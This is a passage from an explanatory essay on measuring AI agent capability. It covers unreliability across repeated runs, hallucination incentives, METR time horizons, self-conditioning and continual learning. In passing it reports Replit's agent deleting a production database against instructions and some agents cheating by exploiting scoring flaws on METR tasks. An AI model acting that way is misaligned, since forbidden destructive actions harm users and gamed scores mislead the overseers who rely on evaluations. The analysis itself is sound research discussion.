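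Finally, the evaluator should put a weaker model in the same harness. If it gains as much and reaches nearly the same score, the harness is probably supplying the solution. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with preserved reasoning and compaction, while Astra scored at least 96.7% with the same kinds of help. The models played different games, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the memory features alone don't solve the games. Anthropic's finding that memory helped Fable 5 more than Opus 4.8 is consistent with this.

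A new harness can also help weak and strong models equally by removing a handicap they share. If the old harness cut off every answer after ten words, fixing that will help both without supplying any solutions. To distinguish the two cases, the evaluator can include problems that the weaker model fails in every harness known to work properly. If the weaker model solves those too in the new harness, the harness is probably supplying the hard part of the solution.

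## Unreliability

Users often complain that a model fails at a task it can do. Given the same request twice, it may write a correct database query the first time and a broken one the second. Optimists take the correct query as proof that the model has the ability, while sceptics say that a model that succeeds only some of the time hasn't learned the task. An average success rate can't settle this, because two very different kinds of model can have the same rate.

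### Two models that both score 80%

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks and both score 80%. One is erratic and solves each task 8 times in 10, while the other is patchy and always solves 80 of the tasks but never the other 20. Giving each model five attempts per task distinguishes them, as repeated attempts do with pass@k.

| Result per task | Erratic model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
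| One run succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| Most of five runs succeed | 94% | 80% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 99.97% | 80% |
| All five runs succeed | 33% | 80% |

If the harness takes the majority answer of five runs, the erratic model needs at least three correct answers. The chance of that is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or 94.2%. With 21 runs it would be 99.9%, but the patchy model wouldn't improve with any number of runs.

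The variance of a single result, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, splits into two parts:

0.16 = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between tasks

Here p is the success rate on one task. All of the erratic model's variance is in the average of p(1 − p), which measures differences between runs of the same task, while all of the patchy model's variance is between tasks. The erratic model is a good candidate for being hobbled, since it has some ability on every task and ordinary software can make up for most of its failures. The patchy model may lack the ability to do 20 of the tasks.

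The 94% figure assumes that the runs fail independently. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that repeated runs are often linked, so their results can differ from this calculation. For example, a model may misread an ambiguous instruction the same way every time. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model solves a task in 40% of runs and its wrong answers agree with one another, the majority of five runs will be right only 32% of the time. A checker that could recognise a correct answer would find at least one among the five in 92% of cases. Voting also requires answers that can match, so it suits sums better than reports.

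### Measurements over repeated runs

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on each task, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of token choice, to zero where they could. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding in the servers' arithmetic.

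They score outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)² and average it over tasks. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic model would score 0.36 and the patchy one 1. Scores based on five runs are somewhat too high, because an inconsistent agent sometimes gets the same result five times by luck. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

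Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists corrected outcome consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87. The original formula gave zero to any task without a unanimous result, which made the agents look much less consistent than they were.

An agent can score high on consistency and still fail most of its tasks. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a page of results for that model, gives it 0.76 for outcome consistency on τ-bench, where it solved only 20.5% of the tasks. The score was high because the model mostly failed the same tasks every time.

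Each agent's accuracy and consistency, corrected for luck in five runs, give an estimate of how much of the variance in its results lies between runs. That share is about a quarter to just over a third for the four most accurate agents, which solved 75% to 80% of tasks, and about a third to just over a half for the other eleven. The estimate is rough because the tracker combines two benchmarks, but it suggests that the best agents are closer to the patchy model than to the erratic one.

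*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives similar evidence from a different set of 87 tasks. For an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet, about 22% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same task, and the rest from differences between tasks. The agent passed 19.3% of runs. It passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 every time. Even a perfect checker that picked the best of the five runs would have raised its success rate only to 27.6%.

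Agents also differ in consistency. On 50 of these tasks, GPT-Sol's scores varied between runs on 18% of tasks and Sonnet's on 46%. But in the separate test on all 87 tasks, Sonnet's scores had varied on only 25%, so a single set of repeats can misrepresent an agent's consistency.

An engineer could make the runs identical by removing the randomness and the rounding differences. The erratic model would then resemble the patchy one, always succeeding or always failing at a given task. It would look consistent without having gained any ability, and a small change in the prompt could change which tasks it solved. Evaluators therefore need to vary the prompt's wording as well as repeat the run.

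### Sensitivity to rewording

Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task, then divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals. The 15 agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy. In a separate test, they made tools fail at random, with errors such as timeouts. Twelve agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did when the wording changed.

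Rewording tasks hurt agents' performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer-service requests lead to only a few sensible actions however they are worded, whereas an agent that reads one of GAIA's research questions slightly differently can start a different search.

If an agent solves a task when it is worded one way but not another, and the successes aren't luck, that is good evidence of latent ability, because a faithful paraphrase supplies none of the solution. That ability is of little help to users, who have no way of knowing which wording will work.

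### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent, after every task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration measures whether the stated confidence matches the success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would score 0.5. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and a measure that combines calibration with discrimination.

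| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Researchers have concluded that 24 months of fast progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

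The comparison partly reflects the scale, though, because a score that starts at 0.69 has less room to rise than one that starts at 17%. Between the two agents in the table, the failure rate fell by about three quarters and the shortfall in reliability by about half. Reliability still improved less, but the difference is smaller than the raw scores suggest. The study also used only one harness per benchmark and predates GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether reliability has caught up in the newest systems.

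Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, that extending the trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability within three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Confident false answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Choosing the most common of several answers can't recover a date that the model never learned, even though hallucinations look like erratic behaviour.

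Kalai and colleagues trace the problem first to pretraining. A model can learn the rules of spelling from examples, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. To make this precise, they imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

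error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is how often the model generates an error, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated at that threshold. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it misclassifies about half the statements, and the bound on its error rate approaches 100%.

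A related result predicts how common such errors will be. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample misses. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

This applies to well-calibrated base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise prints "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could teach a model to abstain too, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right beats abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit.

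Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three times as much as it would at 50%, that is, three points instead of one. If the argument is right, part of the problem is an incentive that developers can change with ordinary post-training.

 

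Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical argument and a review of benchmarks, but no experiment in which a model trained under the new scoring hallucinates less. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, has no standard of truth beyond the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it made a statement not found there, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes, for simplicity, that the training data contains no errors.

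Incentives also can't explain every false answer, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The word was in the prompt, so the model wasn't missing a fact. It may have struggled because it processes the word as a few tokens instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Penalizing V3 for guessing would at best have made it decline to answer.

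The most serious difficulty is that a model can abstain selectively only if it can tell its likely mistakes from its likely successes. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but it would answer nothing at a confidence threshold of 75% and everything at a threshold of 50%. The most accurate agent in the Princeton results comes close to this, with a discrimination score of 0.54. Some of the missing ability may be latent, since Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that models' activations carry information about whether their answers are correct. But a model that abstained perfectly would still need a search tool or more training to learn the birthday.

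### Whether reliability is part of a skill

Sceptics can argue that having a skill includes being reliable at it. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues note that people expect a reliable coworker to get the same thing right today and tomorrow, cope with imperfect conditions and admit to being unsure. An agent that grants a refund in three runs and refuses the same request in two doesn't seem to have mastered the refund policy. Most definitions of capability also require reliable success. For high-stakes work without supervision, the researchers think agents need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Small failure rates also add up over long tasks, and the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability are much shorter than those they can complete with 50%.

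Optimists reply that people make mistakes too, and that organisations cope by checking their work. Newspapers employ editors, and programmers run tests and review one another's code. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became widely used despite their errors because a person reviews the output. Comparing an unchecked agent with a person whose colleagues catch the mistakes would be unfair. Their study tested only AI agents, so it doesn't show whether people would be more consistent on the same tasks.

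Checking works best when mistakes are easy to spot and reverse. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to, and a review afterwards could not have prevented the damage. Checking also takes more work when an agent doesn't indicate which answers are doubtful. If an agent makes ten mistakes in 100 tasks and flags exactly those ten, a reviewer has to check only ten outputs, but if its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the reviewer has to check all 100. The reply therefore holds for work that somebody can check easily, but it doesn't show that an agent could do the job alone.

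### What checking and training can remove

A good checker can remove much of the variation between runs. Without one, a harness can still compare several runs and send disagreements to a person. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents answering research questions took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, and inconsistency predicted failure. Comparing runs would catch the invented birthdays, which differed each time, but would work less well for the letter count, where the wrong answers were often the same.

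Some failures that recur on every run are also removable. While auditing their GAIA harness, the Princeton researchers found that agents had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because the harness was missing a software component. The agents' results on those tasks looked exactly like the patchy model's.

Training can hide an ability by accident, too. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model whose score on a set of reasoning problems fell by almost half after further pretraining. It often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because a mistake in the training set-up had stopped it from learning when to end its text. Correcting the mistake raised the score from 25.1 to 66.4 with the same training data. On the 2026 AIME mathematics problems, however, the model solved none even in 128 attempts, so neither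 voting nor a checker could have helped. After training on examples chosen to match its weaknesses, it solved 26.7% of the problems at least once in as many attempts.

Recent models are considerably better at estimating how often they fail (calibration) and at following rules such as verifying a customer's identity. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for both, but can't confirm it because the companies don't publish their methods. Recent models are also modestly less sensitive to wording. The ability to tell which tasks they have failed (discrimination) has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, which tests open-ended work and on which some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

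## Coherence over long tasks

An agent can be good at every part of a project and still fail to finish it. One possible cause is that small errors add up, since a longer project has more steps that can go wrong. Another is that the agent loses track of its plan, so it forgets earlier decisions, repeats work or drifts away from the goal. Forecasters need to know which cause is responsible. If small errors are the problem, slightly more accurate steps will make much longer projects possible. An agent that loses track of its plan may instead need better memory or a new kind of training.

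### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task. If the mistakes are independent,

chance of success = p^n

An agent's chance of completing n steps without error falls to one half when n = ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. On a 1,000-step project, the 99% agent would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts and the 99.9% agent 37% of the time.

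Sinha, Arun and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a single-step test, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

In most real work, a mistake doesn't ruin the task if somebody notices it in time. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors in time does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and fixes none. Success on long tasks therefore depends as much on recovering from mistakes as on avoiding them.

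### Ord's half-life

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to an agent's success rate at different task lengths. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent is usually several times faster than the person.

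Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, provided it has not failed already. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then succeeds at a task of length t with probability

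S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

In Ord's model, an agent fails at a constant rate over the length of a task, so one with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and its 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord thought the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

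The model did fairly well on the best agent of early 2025 but badly on a later one. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon on its original set of tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds to 4 hours 50.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
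| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

On tasks of 27 minutes, Ord's model expects Opus 4.5 to succeed 94% of the time, not 80%.

A blog post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, offers a rival explanation without a chain of steps. It treats each attempt as a match between the agent and the task, with the task's length as its strength. By the standard formula, the agent wins with probability h/(h + t), where h is its 50% horizon and t is the task's length, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. This gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is exactly right, but 72 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is still far too long.

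### Does the risk change as a task goes on?

Opus 4.5's low 80% horizon suggests that most of its risk of error comes early in a task, rather than growing as the task goes on. An agent whose errors became more frequent would do very well on short tasks and much worse on longer ones, so its 80% horizon would be close to its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 instead does worse than expected on short tasks.

Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, examined this with a Weibull curve, which has an extra number for how the hazard changes over time. A value of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls. Hamilton got between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The title's paradox concerns large, long-lived animals, which would die of cancer before reaching maturity if their cells went wrong as often as those of small animals. They have probably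 evolved better error correction, and Hamilton asks whether larger models will also become better at correcting errors. The analysis persuaded Ord, who wrote in February 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

Ord had already noticed that people's success rates fall more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. Ord gave the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%. By his rule that doubling a task's length squares the success rate, it should be 0.4%, so the difference between the prediction and the data is larger than he thought. People may be better than AI models at repairing their mistakes. But METR's data also combine people of different skill, and the most skilled account for more of the successes on long tasks, which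 could also make the combined success rate fall more slowly.

Differences between tasks can have the same effect on an agent's curve. Suppose half of all tasks are familiar to an agent, which has a half-life of 24 hours on them, and the other half are unfamiliar, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each kind. At four hours, the agent succeeds at 89% of the familiar tasks and 6% of the unfamiliar ones. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 205 minutes, from which Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 66 minutes. The true figure is 41 minutes, because even short tasks include many unfamiliar ones. The agent seems less likely to fail the longer it works only because most of its long successes are on familiar tasks. Ord described this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

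METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how difficult they are for a model. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks, rather than two thirds.

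Success rates inside OpenAI also fall slowly as tasks get longer. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the longer tasks are about twice as long, the second figure would be 21% under a constant hazard. Success also varied by the kind of task, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

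Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve of the usual form cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however much data METR collects. Repeated runs can help test for one. If the hazard within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours of successful work. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this means that doubling a task's length roughly triples the accumulated risk, so the hazard rises with length, contrary to what Hamilton and Ord concluded.

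This result is fragile. In METR's original set of tasks, all five leading models seemed to have a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs from separate batches, but in the newer set only three of five did. When Zhao used only the newer tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten models clearly did. AI assistants also did much of the mathematics and drafting, though Zhao reports having checked the proofs and results. Even if the rise is real, it could be because errors become more frequent as an agent works, or because a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for the agent from the start. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators would have to run the same task at several lengths, and METR's data don't include such runs.

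### What happens after a mistake

Sinha and colleagues tested this more directly by giving models all the knowledge and the full plan needed for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed when simple tasks became long enough. Sinha and colleagues attribute these failures to mistakes in execution, not an inability to reason.

However, models became more likely to make a mistake when their context contained mistakes from earlier turns, and the length of the context didn't fully explain this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that pretraining teaches models to continue a text the way it began, and a text full of errors is likely to be followed by more errors.

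Self-conditioning begins only after an agent's first mistake, so it makes no difference to a task that a single mistake ruins. It matters for work in which the agent could recover. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% afterward. Over 1,000 steps, it will leave whoever checks the work about 46 mistakes to repair instead of ten.

Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, so scale alone doesn't fix it. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect and also let it complete much longer tasks in a single turn. This weakness therefore looks removable by a kind of post-training that labs already use. A harness might also help by deleting faulty steps from the context, but it would first have to identify them, and an agent that could do that reliably would already have less of a problem.

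Giving the models a plan also limits what the experiment can show. In real projects, an agent usually has to make the plan and change it when something unexpected happens. A model might carry out a thousand given steps perfectly and still be unable to make or revise a plan.

### Running a simulated business

Some long jobs hardly test coherence. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

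In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tried to isolate this kind of coherence by making each subtask very simple. They cite John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggested that models could match experts in many fields but were missing the long-term coherence they needed to do most remote work as agents. In the simulation, an agent runs a vending machine for a long time and manages its money and other resources. The agents' performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on.

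Strict compounding of errors doesn't explain this deterioration well, since a poor decision about a vending machine loses money but need not end the business. An agent that made occasional independent mistakes would earn at a fairly steady rate, though somewhat less than it could. Deterioration suggests that something carries over from earlier steps. It could be self-conditioning, a false belief that the agent keeps acting on (as when Claude misplaced a building in its Pokémon notes), or a plan it has lost track of.

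An evaluator could separate some of these causes by stopping a failing run, clearing the context and restarting the agent with an accurate summary of the business. If the agent recovered, the accumulated context had been holding it back, and a better harness might prevent the decline. If it soon made the same bad decisions, the cause would more likely be in the model. The test would be less clear if the summary also contained a new plan, because the evaluator would have done part of the agent's job.

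### The trend in time horizons

Newer agents complete much longer tasks. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, and Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours later that year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was about 12 hours. In January she had expected the leading model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but she now considered that forecast much too conservative. By May, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

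Horizons also seem to be growing faster. METR's original study found that they doubled about every seven months. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, it got a similar doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but only 89 days for the period since 2024.

The highest of these estimates are very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours on this set is unreliable. Some agents also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, so METR has people review suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended on how it counted such runs.

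In November 2026, METR replaced the old measurements with those in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length still doubles about every 3.6 months. This account is third-hand, but it agrees with the earlier trend. Doubling every four months from 12 hours in February would give about 55 hours by November.

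A week of METR's tasks differs from a week of office work, however. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and need no knowledge of an existing project. A task that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours might take an experienced colleague much less time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with data from OpenAI and Google about agents in their own research. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

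Naam grants that unfamiliarity with a project could account for a factor of up to ten, because METR's human testers work more slowly than a specialist would. That leaves a factor of three or four to explain. Part of that may have little to do with task length. If an agent fails at more than a fifth of tasks because it lacks a particular skill, it has no 80% horizon, even if it can follow a plan for weeks. The large differences between kinds of research work at OpenAI suggest that something like this lowers Naam's figures. The figures are good evidence that agents can't yet do most research tasks alone, but weaker evidence that agents lose coherence after 15 minutes.

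Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But from March to October, success rates rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both findings can be true if agents improved mostly on long tasks they used to fail but kept failing some shorter ones.

### A gap that has narrowed gradually

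If a single handicap had caused the failures on long tasks, removing it should have produced a sudden jump in models that already existed. Aschenbrenner's description of an agent that needs only a few extra skills and more room to think suggests something like this. METR's record instead shows a long series of improvements from one model to the next. The record doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the harness, because METR chooses a suitable harness for each model before testing it. Running an old model in the newest harness would help separate them. If Opus 4.5 could now do a week's work, the obstacle in 2025 was mostly the harness.

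If there were a fixed barrier, newer models would keep improving on short tasks but would all stall at about the same task length. Sceptics could once have suggested a barrier at tasks of a day or a week, but neither length seems to have stopped the trend. Compounding helps explain why progress can be so regular. In Ord's original model, halving the rate of failure doubles the length of task an AI can complete at any given level of reliability, so steady reductions in error are enough without a single breakthrough. The model is wrong in detail, but the same reasoning applies to each kind of task separately.

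The evidence best fits a deficit that ordinary training gradually reduces. This supports the optimists' forecast of improvement, but not quite their explanation that the limitation is a removable handicap. Each new model seems to have acquired reliability that its predecessor lacked, and nobody has shown that the older model had it all along. Sceptics can fairly call this a missing capability, but that doesn't imply it will take long to supply.

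The trend is also weak evidence about work that no program can score, where an agent may stay coherent for a week and still produce something useless. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems for its November update, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because nothing can check the results quickly and reliably.

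## Continual learning

Most current AI systems don't have continual learning built in, as Andrew Lampinen notes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* An agent that has spent a week on one project usually starts the next knowing no more than it did when it started the first.

Deployed models don't learn from use because using a model and training it are separate computations. To produce an answer, a server passes text through the network and picks the next token, without changing any weights. Learning from the answer would require judging whether it was good, working out how to adjust each weight, and making the adjustments. Developers do this before release and then stop. Every customer uses the same frozen weights, and each session starts afresh. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for testing and aligning models assume a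 single static model. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the weights fixed, since a model that kept learning could drift away from the version that passed the tests.

### Patel's case

Patel has probably done more than anyone to make continual learning a central issue in forecasting. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours on small AI tools to tidy the show's transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, purely textual tasks, and they didn't improve because he couldn't give them the kind of general feedback that people learn from. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked.

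He compared prompting to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes notes on what went wrong for the next student, who has never held a saxophone, and the process repeats without anyone learning to play, however good the notes become.

Patel granted that models improve within a session. If he rewrote a few bad paragraphs and showed the model the result, its next suggestions were good, but it lost this sense of his style when the session ended. Summaries didn't reliably save such knowledge. Claude Code sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because its summary of the conversation left out the reason for the change.

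He concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his channel as well as a human editor would. In December 2025 he said he expected gradual progress and no single breakthrough, much as in-context learning has kept improving since GPT-3. He thought laboratories would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

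The saxophone comparison suits Patel's argument because playing an instrument is very hard to put into words. Much office work is easier to describe, and Patel made an exception for software engineering because so much of it is already text. So his argument is strongest for jobs that depend on taste or unwritten habits.

### Building around the gap

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel had given up too early. If a few rewritten paragraphs can teach a model Patel's style, Patel could include a collection of them in every prompt. A programmer can explain an improvement in a comment beside the code, so that a model about to remove the improvement sees the reason for it. Mowshowitz also pointed out that companies train some employees for years before their work is worth their pay, and that hardly anyone had invested as much in teaching an AI one particular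 job. He was inclined to bet against Patel's date of 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt, who was first author on the password-lock experiments, made a different objection, which Mowshowitz reprints. People at work mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning could do much the same. Current models learn this way less well because they are poor judges of their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy product. He also thought that something other than a lack of learning on the job was holding up most useful tasks.

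Nathan Lambert goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning in Patel's sense doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. He expects somebody to solve it eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI. Until then, bigger models with more context would have to make up for its absence.

### Keeping everything in the context

The simplest substitute is to keep all of the agent's experience in its context window. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, an eight-hour working day is 48,000 tokens. A window of a million tokens would hold about 21 such days, and Patel's video editor would need roughly six million for its first six months. Windows that long may arrive soon, since Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. Epoch AI also warns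 that running models on very long contexts could be too slow or expensive without better hardware and algorithms.

A model may still fail to learn from text that fits in its context window. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge supplied in the prompt. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Newer models may well do better, but changing how the context is handled doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve representative methods gave only limited gains over putting the full context in the prompt.

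Models do better when the context contains their own past attempts. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model 109 tasks in four groups, with each group sharing an environment such as a code repository or database. The model made 16 parallel attempts at each new task, which were scored before it could learn from them, so it could benefit only from experience with earlier tasks.

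In one version, the weights stayed fixed and the harness put one successful attempt per earlier task into the context, until the space set aside for them ran out. In another, reinforcement learning updated a small set of added weights after every round of attempts. A third version used both methods. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over five task orders.

| What carried over between tasks | Code repository | File-system apps | Simulated laboratory | Database | Average |
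|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weight updates | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past successes in the context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

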